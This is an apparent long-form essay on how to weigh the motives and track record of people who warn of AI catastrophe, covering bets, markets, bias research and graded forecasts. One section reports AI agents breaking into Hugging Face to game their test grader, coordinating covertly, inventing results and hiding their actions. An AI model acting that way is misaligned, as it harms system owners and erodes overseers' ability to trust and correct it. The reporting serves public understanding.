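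Of the 23 followers in the analysis, 22 would not wait for less than $500. The researchers made the same offer to 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a Judgment Day but set no date for it, and the median Adventist would accept $7 in four weeks instead of $5 now. That choice suggests that a dollar in four weeks is worth about 5/7 of a dollar now. If a follower was equally patient and needed at least $500, they saw at most a 5 / (500 × 5/7), or 1.4%, chance that the money would still be useful, so they were at least 98.6% sure that the world they knew was about to end. The sample was small, and about half of the people approached declined after reading the consent form, but it would be hard to find better evidence that people meant what they said.

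A speaker's motive hardly matters if people can check the claim without trusting the speaker, as when an electrician points to scorched insulation. But people can often check only the less important parts of a warning of catastrophe, which is also a problem with Mazur's hallmarks. Checking also takes skill, so most of the public ends up trusting the people who did it.

### Betting on the end of the world

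People who doubt that warners mean what they say often challenge them to bet. A warner who won a bet on extinction would be dead and unable to collect, so the economist Bryan Caplan paid in advance when he bet against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. As Caplan explains in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he gave Yudkowsky $100 in early 2017, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

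The bet is in effect a $100 loan from Caplan, and Yudkowsky repays $200 after 13 years only if he survives. If Yudkowsky could otherwise have borrowed at 2% a year above inflation, a $100 loan would have cost him about $129. The expected cost of Caplan's loan is $200 multiplied by the probability of survival, so it is the better deal only if Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom above about 35%. Someone who puts it at 10% should refuse the bet, even though a 10% chance of human extinction would be a very good reason for alarm. Caplan sees the bet mainly as a prediction that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years.

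The sums are also small enough for other motives to matter. Yudkowsky wanted the announcement of the bet to include that he strongly preferred the world not to end and was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect record of winning bets.

Greg Colbourn, another pessimist about AI, has since risked more. In a bet running to the end of 2027, he took €10,000 from someone who wanted to raise money for animal welfare and put the chance of extinction at one in ten million a year. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* reports that Colbourn thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work, was at most five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom. In 2026, he also accepted $250 from Caplan on the same terms as Yudkowsky (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). If Caplan wins, he will double his money in less than four years, so at a 2%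 interest rate the bet makes sense for Colbourn only if he thinks the chance of doom by 2030 is above about 46%.

Colbourn's bets are good evidence that he believes what he says, but almost no evidence about whether he is right, because his opponents are just as willing to bet.

A bet on catastrophe still has problems when the optimist pays up front. A pessimist who is right gets only a few years to enjoy the money. The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to be able to repay, though the pessimist expects never to have to and may spend it all.

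Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years. That is a fair challenge to people who are nearly certain the end is close, but a much weaker one to people who think there is a 10% chance of doom in the next ten years. If they borrow $100 at 5% above inflation, they will owe $163 after ten years, with a 90% chance of being alive to pay it. Their expected repayment is $147, equivalent to borrowing at 3.9% above inflation. That discount might justify a slightly larger mortgage, but hardly heavy borrowing.

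A bet works better if both sides would survive either outcome. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if real American output per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) measures growth from the previous peak, so a recovery from a slump does not count. At these odds, MacAskill's side of the bet is attractive to anyone who thinks the chance of such growth is above 20%.

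Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, expected AI to change the world economy dramatically but was undecided about whether the change would be good or bad. Under an earlier bet, described in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if such a change, for better or worse, plausibly happens by the end of 2044. Caplan judges what is plausible. Both bets can show who understood the pace of AI better, but not whether AI that transforms the economy would go on to kill everyone, which many warners and reassurers disagree about.

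### Should pessimists bet against the stock market?

In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), a post on the blog he co-writes, Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen recommends that pessimists spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that are well "out of the money". These options give the holder the right to sell an asset at a fixed price far below today's, so they are cheap and pay off only after a steep fall. Cowen argues that many AI disasters would involve a period of great worry before everyone died, and that holders of puts could cash in during that period. He suspects that pessimists don't buy puts because, deep down, they don't expect things to turn out so badly.

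Cowen was replying to the journalist Tom Chivers, who had said that he expected AI to boost the economy enormously but saw a real risk that it would kill everyone. A bet against the market would lose money if the economy boomed, and nobody could collect on it if everyone died suddenly. It would pay off only if markets crashed long enough before the disaster for the winner to spend the money.

Suppose $10,000 of put options would pay $500,000 in a crash, so they break even if the chance of a crash is 2% a year. A pessimist thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is about 1% a year, and that half of such catastrophes would begin with a crash. The expected payout from those crashes is 0.5% of $500,000, or $2,500. Crashes with other causes would add to the payout, and some people would pay $10,000 anyway, as they would for insurance, but a sincere pessimist could reasonably decline to buy the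 options.

Learning that a warner has no puts should hardly change anyone's view of the warner's honesty. Even if buying puts were sensible, few people of any opinion trade options. Suppose 5% of sincere warners and 1% of insincere ones would buy them. Then 95% of the sincere and 99% of the insincere would not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.96.

Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, writes that the investment advice he has heard from people worried about AI safety is mostly optimistic. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which turned out well. Some recommend call options, which pay if the market rises sharply. They expect AI to become extremely powerful, and for an investor that matters more than the chance of extinction. In market terms, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing for them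 that their position is so hard to tell apart from optimism. For the same reason, getting rich from Nvidia is evidence that someone who warns about AI foresaw its progress, but not that they are right about its dangers.

Cowen had made a sharper argument two years earlier in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024). Some pessimists had told him that the end would come as a complete surprise because an advanced AI would deceive people. He replied that if markets will not fall even partly in advance, then neither events nor further thought about the pessimists' arguments will persuade any investor whose trades could move prices. The pessimists are therefore predicting that their own ideas will fail to convince those investors. This is a problem for anyone who claims that the evidence is already overwhelming, but less of a problem for people who think the evidence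 is uncertain, or that investors could believe them and still buy shares in the hope of a boom first.

Other researchers have tried to infer from interest rates what investors as a whole believe about AI. In 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or dead, so either expectation should raise real interest rates. They concluded from low 30- to 50-year rates that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it.

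Later work makes the signal harder to interpret. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. In a simple model, this could mean that the average release lowered the perceived annual chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. It could also mean that investors came to expect slower consumption growth.

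But Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which of these readings, or several others, is right. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which the safe interest rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. If rapid progress in AI can push rates in either direction, low rates are weak evidence that investors have dismissed the warnings.

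### Duelling accusations of bias

People on either side of a debate can find a motive for the other side's view. In his 2019 essay, Alexander uses the example of colonising the Moon. Supporters might have read too much science fiction, or work for firms that would win the contracts. Opponents might dislike technology, or reject the idea because a president they dislike supports it. He can also argue that he himself is biased towards conservative views because he is well off, straight, white and male, or towards liberal views because he is an atheist psychiatrist in San Francisco.

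For warnings in general, Astral Codex Ten contrasts a supposed human tendency to worry too much with a tendency to ignore problems that would be frightening to think about or expensive to fix. Both tendencies seem real. To decide which one to correct for, we would need to count groundless panics and neglected dangers, the same count that the coffee argument lacked.

People are also poor judges of where bias lies. In three surveys by Pronin, Lin and Ross (*The Bias Blind Spot*, 2002), people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. Some may have been right, but in a follow-up, people who had rated themselves as better than average insisted their ratings were accurate and objective, even after reading how bias could have affected them. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) cites studies that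 found the same pattern in children.

*Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2007) gives two main reasons, besides the wish to think well of oneself, why people see bias in others more readily than in themselves. People look inward for signs of their own bias, although bias usually works without their noticing. They also assume that they see the world as it is, so they conclude that anyone who sees it differently must be biased. Warners and reassurers who search their consciences and find no self-interest have therefore learned little about whether they are biased.

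If people accuse their opponents of bias in nearly every serious disagreement, whether or not the opponents are biased, an accusation is weak evidence of bias, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Alexander describes an experiment in which supporters of Israel and supporters of the Palestinians watched the same video, which its makers had tried to keep neutral. Each group thought the video favoured the other side.

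Alexander still thinks it can be useful to mention bias. Doing so may reveal a surprising fact, such as that a drug's manufacturer ran the only trial showing that it works. It also helps to measure the bias or suggest a less biased source. Saying "You work in the industry" does none of these things if everybody already knows it. Alexander thinks people do best when they look for bias in themselves, since they can respond by seeking out the evidence they have been avoiding. Research on the bias blind spot suggests that this is harder than he makes it sound.

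### Whether it helps to declare an interest

Making speakers declare their motives can backfire, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. People generally did not discount biased advice enough, even when they knew about the adviser's conflict of interest. Advisers sometimes gave more biased advice after disclosing the conflict, partly because they felt they had given fair warning and partly because they expected listeners to discount what they said.

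Suppose an adviser gains if a client overestimates the value of a jar of coins worth $20. Without disclosing this interest, the adviser says $24 and the client believes it. After disclosing it, the adviser says $30, and the client cautiously takes off $4 but still believes $26, which is further from the truth. Someone who warns of catastrophe and says "I should admit that my organisation raises money on this issue" could mislead listeners in the same way.

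Later experiments suggest that this depends on the setting. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used jars of coins, but gave the advisers a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that laboratory results are mixed, with feedback, penalties or social norms reducing the harmful effects in some experiments. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. In medicine, their main concern, bias is often unintentional, and they think a conflict remains dangerous even after the doctor has disclosed it.

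No one seems to have run such an experiment on warnings of catastrophe. Conditions there are less favourable to disclosure than in most markets for advice, because a sincerely biased warner has no lie to confess, and listeners may never get the feedback they need to judge how much to discount a warning. Disclosure also works best for financial motives, since a fee is much easier to declare than a wish to be important or a fear of losing one's friends.

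## How warnings about AI have fared so far

Listeners who can't tell how much a motive shaped a warning can still check how similar warnings turned out. This doesn't work for forecasts of human extinction, because no one would be left to record a correct one. But people who worry about AI have also warned of misuse, systems escaping their operators' control, job losses and very fast progress, and enough time has passed to check some of those warnings.

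### GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of writing for several plausible paragraphs, but withheld the full version. The company feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full one in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Sceptics have cited the episode ever since as an example of an AI company raising a false alarm.

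OpenAI's warning was probably a false alarm about GPT-2 itself. In August 2019, two students at Brown University published a model of the same size, built to match GPT-2, and no wave of abuse followed. This weakens the argument that OpenAI prevented harm by delaying GPT-2's release. The warning was also mild. OpenAI said at the time that it was not sure it had made the right decision. The precaution made other researchers wait nine months, so even a small chance of serious misuse might have justified it.

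The broader fear about what such programs would lead to has held up better. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and got into a few of them.

The more alarming forecasts of misuse have not come true so far. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast how AI would develop up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got almost everything right, but lists a rise in AI-generated propaganda among his misses. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, worked with Kokotajlo on AI 2027, so he is not an independent judge. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that AI capable of causing billions of dollars of damage or hundreds of deaths seemed likely to arrive that year.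 Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly check of public forecasts, marks this as likely false.

Warnings about biological weapons are harder to score. AI 2027 predicted that AI systems would soon be able to give terrorists substantial help in designing them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the scenario's own team at the AI Futures Project, considers this on track because OpenAI and Anthropic have moved their models into higher risk categories for biology. That is weak confirmation, since a company may move a model up simply because it can't rule out the danger.

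### Agents that broke into other systems

In 2016 Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and five other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They warned that a system trained to earn a high score might find a way to earn it without doing the job. For example, a cleaning robot that gets a reward whenever it sees no mess might switch off its camera. They did not say when this would happen, and for years most real examples came from simulations and video games.

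In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had been giving the agents cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible, and meant each agent to work alone. But about 1,200 of them found a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 eventually joined the attack, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*.

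The agents were trying to do well in their tests. OpenAI first reported that they had wanted to steal the solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's investigators found a slightly different motive. As Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) summarizes it, the agents wanted to trick the automated system that marked their answers, and the attack became part of their research into how to do it. This is very close to what the 2016 paper described.

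Anthropic and Meta have reported similar but smaller cases. The Decoder reports that in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, METR had documented 44 incidents at the major AI companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had invented results, and some had tried to hide what they had done. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many tasks agents completed honestly.

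Outsiders still have an incomplete picture of the July attack. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been breaking through various systems unnoticed for two months, but that OpenAI limited METR's investigation to one week of that period. The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on an AI model that had taken part in the attack. METR's chief scientist called the model's analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The investigators never caught the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

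The warning that capable agents would cheat on their tests and break rules to do it has come true, which disproves the claim that AI systems would only ever do what people told them. The cheating happened at companies that had strong reasons to prevent it, and the companies themselves disclosed the main cases.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast Landau-Taylor criticised, was one of METR's investigators. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". There is no agreed scale for measuring that distance. The agents coordinated and tried to keep their plans secret, as a takeover would require, but they were pursuing a test score, and people could still stop them after noticing what they were doing. A takeover would also require agents to keep control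 when people tried to take it back.

Suppose a listener began with a 5% probability that AI will kill everyone unless people change course. Incidents like these were perhaps 90% likely by now if that danger is real, and still, say, 45% likely if it isn't, because careless or badly trained agents would also cheat. The likelihood ratio is two, so the listener should move from 5% to about 9.5%. If such capable agents had never misbehaved, the listener should have dropped to about 1% on the same assumptions. Someone who thinks cheating was almost certain in either case should hardly move.

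### The jobs that were going to disappear

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, now one of the best-known people warning that AI might wipe out humanity, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both periods have passed, and hospitals still need radiologists. Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, which is one part of the job. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed. This anonymous website follows only 11 forecasts, which it chose for being loud, so its score of one hit and four misses means little.

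Other warnings about jobs have been less precise. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating which jobs machines could technically do, though people often repeat the figure as a prediction of mass unemployment. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, a period that ends in 2030.

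AI had had no large effects on employment or economic output by October 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Averages can hide losses among particular groups, such as first-time job seekers, but of the four kinds of warning, those about jobs still have the worst record on timing. Forecasters tended to assume that once a machine could do the main task in a job, employers would soon do without the worker. Ehrlich made a similar mistake when he extrapolated one trend and overlooked how people would respond to it.

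### How AI 2027 graded itself

AI 2027 is unusually easy to score because it includes numbers and dates for developments well before the catastrophe at the end of its story. In early 2026, its team compared its forecasts for 2025 with what had happened.

| Forecast in AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
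| The leading company's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
| Rivals would be three to nine months behind the leader | The gap was about two months at most |

The AI Futures Project estimated that, overall, progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so a year of the scenario's events would take about 18 months. The programming test was further behind than the table suggests, because the best score was already 72% when the scenario came out and rose by only about a fifth of the predicted gain.

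Although it is easy to be too generous when grading your own forecasts, this team chose one of the less flattering methods. Averaging the individual forecasts would have given 75% instead, but the team rejected that figure because seven of the 15 forecasts were about computing power, which it considered less important. It also published the full list so that others could check it. The team had more room to be generous when grading its descriptions without numbers, most of which it judged to be on pace.

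On this evidence the team expected AI to progress from automating all programming to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030, rather than in 2027. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shortened only slightly. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was now speeding up its own development five months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027. They all expected AI systems to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

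Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found after an 11-week investigation that scores on a combined index of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast at Anthropic since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo, who made the boldest forecast in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of that by November.

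The finding surprised other worried people too. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face attack with Cotra, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Events moved faster than these warners had predicted, which would not have happened if they simply said whatever sounded most alarming. The AI Futures Project had also lengthened its forecasts during 2025, when progress looked slower.

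But there are good reasons to be careful with the new estimate. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to go faster. Anthropic's staff also told METR that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but people are bad at judging this. In an earlier randomised trial by METR, programmers took longer to finish tasks with AI tools but believed the tools had saved them time.

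Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the strongest evidence on the other side. Data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that the pieces of real research AI can handle are much shorter than tests imply. Tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and real work is messier. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than AI 2027 had predicted. Naam's data don't cover Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they studied. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that progress is getting harder to measure.

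Like the bets on economic growth, AI 2027's forecasts of how fast AI will progress can't settle whether AI will kill everyone, even if they prove accurate. Fast progress matters to that question mainly because it would leave people less time to make the systems safe.

### Forecasts that came too early and too late

Taylor checked 12 forecasts about 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct, and the other ten were false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Amodei had said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor points out that people who expect AI to be impressive soon are more likely to make striking predictions about it, which creates a selection effect.

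The sceptic Gary Marcus made the one correct forecast, which was that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would manage more than four of the difficult tasks on a list he had drawn up with Brundage. But when the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make great advances in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, according to Todd, and OpenAI had announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed that solution and may need years to do so.

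Another prominent sceptic, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave an example in January 2022 of something that no system trained only on text would ever learn. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He thought even a "GPT-5000" would fail to grasp this. Within about a year, people were asking chatbots about this and getting the right answer.

Marking a forecast right or wrong at its deadline doesn't show how far off it was. At the end of 2024, one AI enthusiast on Taylor's list put a 60% chance on an AI system solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, and Taylor marked the forecast false. At about the same time, a survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve a problem of that kind, and their median answer was about 2054. If OpenAI's solution is correct, the enthusiast's forecast was off by nine months and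 the researchers' median by about 28 years.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict important events, provides fairer evidence because it asks everyone on its panel the same questions in advance. In 2026 it concluded that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. According to Todd, a panel member, the institute's superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd also describes his own forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems. He was more optimistic than most and predicted that AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September.

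Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he had reason to favor the conclusion that almost everyone was too cautious. But he reports his own wrong forecasts, and other studies support the conclusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a collection of competition problems. The AI experts did better in the second year, but the superforecasters continued to guess too low.

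Forecasters have sometimes overestimated AI progress, as they did on some measures in a survey discussed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The AI Futures Project notes that respondents expected the top score on the programming test to be 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual top score was 81%. But they underestimated the leading companies' revenue, expecting only about half of what those companies earned.

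Some of the most sweeping forecasts are still unresolved. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades three of his eight main predictions as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong. He had expected freely available models to fade, and they have not. Anthropic predicted AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6%, although Redwood works on the dangers of AI and takes them very seriously.

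Most bold claims about AI have missed their dates, but a listener who presumed they all would miss would have been badly unprepared for what AI could do a year or two later. Sceptics have been most accurate about the economy, where most forecasters also expected little change by now, and least accurate about what AI systems can do in tests.

### The tournament on human extinction

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether people who forecast well are more worried about extinction than others, or less. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, most of them in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts alone and in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for writing explanations that helped others to be accurate. The institute hoped that discussion would bring the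 two groups closer to agreement.

In the forecasting tournament that Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38% (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). The experts knew more about AI, but some had chosen to work on it because they were already worried. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two, which may need different skills from forecasting to 2100.

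By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
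| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were closer each time. If the four results were independent, their ratios could be multiplied, and together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to one. But a single breakthrough in training could raise all four scores together. If the four amount to one result, they favour the experts' view by only between two and four to one.

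Across all 38 questions the two groups did equally well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The experts were closer on AI but lost that advantage on other topics. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, for instance, but the experts more so. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have been closer on AI partly because they expected technology of every kind to advance quickly.

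The institute found almost no correlation between individual participants' near-term accuracy and how likely they thought extinction was. This removes one common reason for siding with the superforecasters, that people with the best records are less alarmed, but it does not support the worried either. The test was limited, because few of the 38 questions were about AI and the participants' scores were close together, so even a real link would have been hard to see. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that continued existing trends.

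The next large set of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will say by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

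## Motives on both sides of the AI risk debate

Forecasts have not settled whether AI could kill everyone, so people on each side often try to explain the other side's view by its motives. Critics of the AI companies say that talk of extinction helps the companies sell their products and shut out competitors. Others answer that the people who call the danger imaginary mostly sell chips, models or shares. The interests are real in both cases, but it is much harder to show that they produced the beliefs.

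### Why a company might want people to fear its product

Most companies play down the dangers of what they sell. AI companies may be an exception, because customers pay for the same abilities that make AI frightening. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, published in Techdirt, compares fear of AI with the earlier alarm over disinformation on Facebook. A machine that could persuade anyone to vote for a candidate could presumably also persuade them to buy a product, so Facebook's critics were unintentionally helping it sell advertisements.

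Anthropic faced the same complaint in April 2026, after it said that its new model, Mythos, was too dangerous for general release. Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, and Anthropic gave access only to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon. *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, a Straits Times column by Parmy Olson, compared this to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 and pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Olson called the company's evidence unsettling, and admitted that without access to the model it was hard to tell how far Anthropic was exaggerating. AI companies later reported weaknesses in encryption to the NSA, which makes it less likely that they simply invent this kind of danger.

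Marketing explains some warnings better than others. If Anthropic says that its model can break into computers, a bank may conclude that the model is powerful enough to be worth buying. But a warning that Anthropic might lose control of its models gives the bank a reason to keep them away from its accounts, though it may still impress some investors.

The second half of the charge concerns regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry or firm shapes rules for its own benefit. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. But California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That fits poorly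 with a plan to hurt start-ups, though a company could support one mild law and hope for stricter ones.

The accusation is stronger when it concerns other rivals. Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing in The Blaze, complains that Anthropic has lobbied to limit sales of advanced chips to China and cast suspicion on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic keeps its own models closed, so it loses revenue whenever a customer switches to a free one. According to Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the AI safety movement, Vice President JD Vance called the big companies' requests for regulation a possible "Trojan horse". As with the bootleggers and Baptists, a restriction on open-weight models could protect both the public from a real danger and Anthropic's profits.

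Those profits now matter to many shareholders. Anthropic priced its first public shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Trading opened the next day at $111.50, which implied a value of about $2 trillion, and *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (WGCU, 2026) gives the closing price as $97.17. Anthropic (2026) reported that it and its shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares in all, worth about $93.5 billion.

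Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of Anthropic, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). If a statement about AI moves the share price by 1%, the seven together gain or lose about $1.5 billion. In September, The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* called it "a curious time" for Anthropic's staff to talk up the destructive power of AI, since the company was about to go public.

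The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that is always raising money can't avoid giving warnings shortly before it raises some. Anthropic also raised $65 billion from investors in May 2026, so any warning it gave between January and the listing came less than six months before either that sale or the listing.

### Alexander's three answers

On Astral Codex Ten in October 2026, Scott Alexander replied that the critics' stories were "clearly false". He argued that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly dumb.

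For the first answer, Alexander cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. He says neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That fits Bengio, who has spent most of his career at a university, better than Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023 and left to speak about the danger. Hinton no longer has a salary to protect, but he formed his views as an insider. Alexander also lists people who left AI companies, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

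Warnings from former employees are good evidence against the charge that only salaries keep people warning of catastrophe. They are weaker as independent confirmation of the danger, because many former employees got their ideas from the same books and colleagues as the people who stayed. Alexander also relies on a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics. It shows that many people outside the companies are worried, but the figures he quotes don't compare academics with company staff, so they cannot show that the two groups are equally worried.

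His second answer is better documented. In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a written debate about the risk from superintelligence. Elon Musk, who now runs an AI company too, called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Nobody had yet paid these men to promote an AI model, so they are very unlikely to have invented the fear to sell one.

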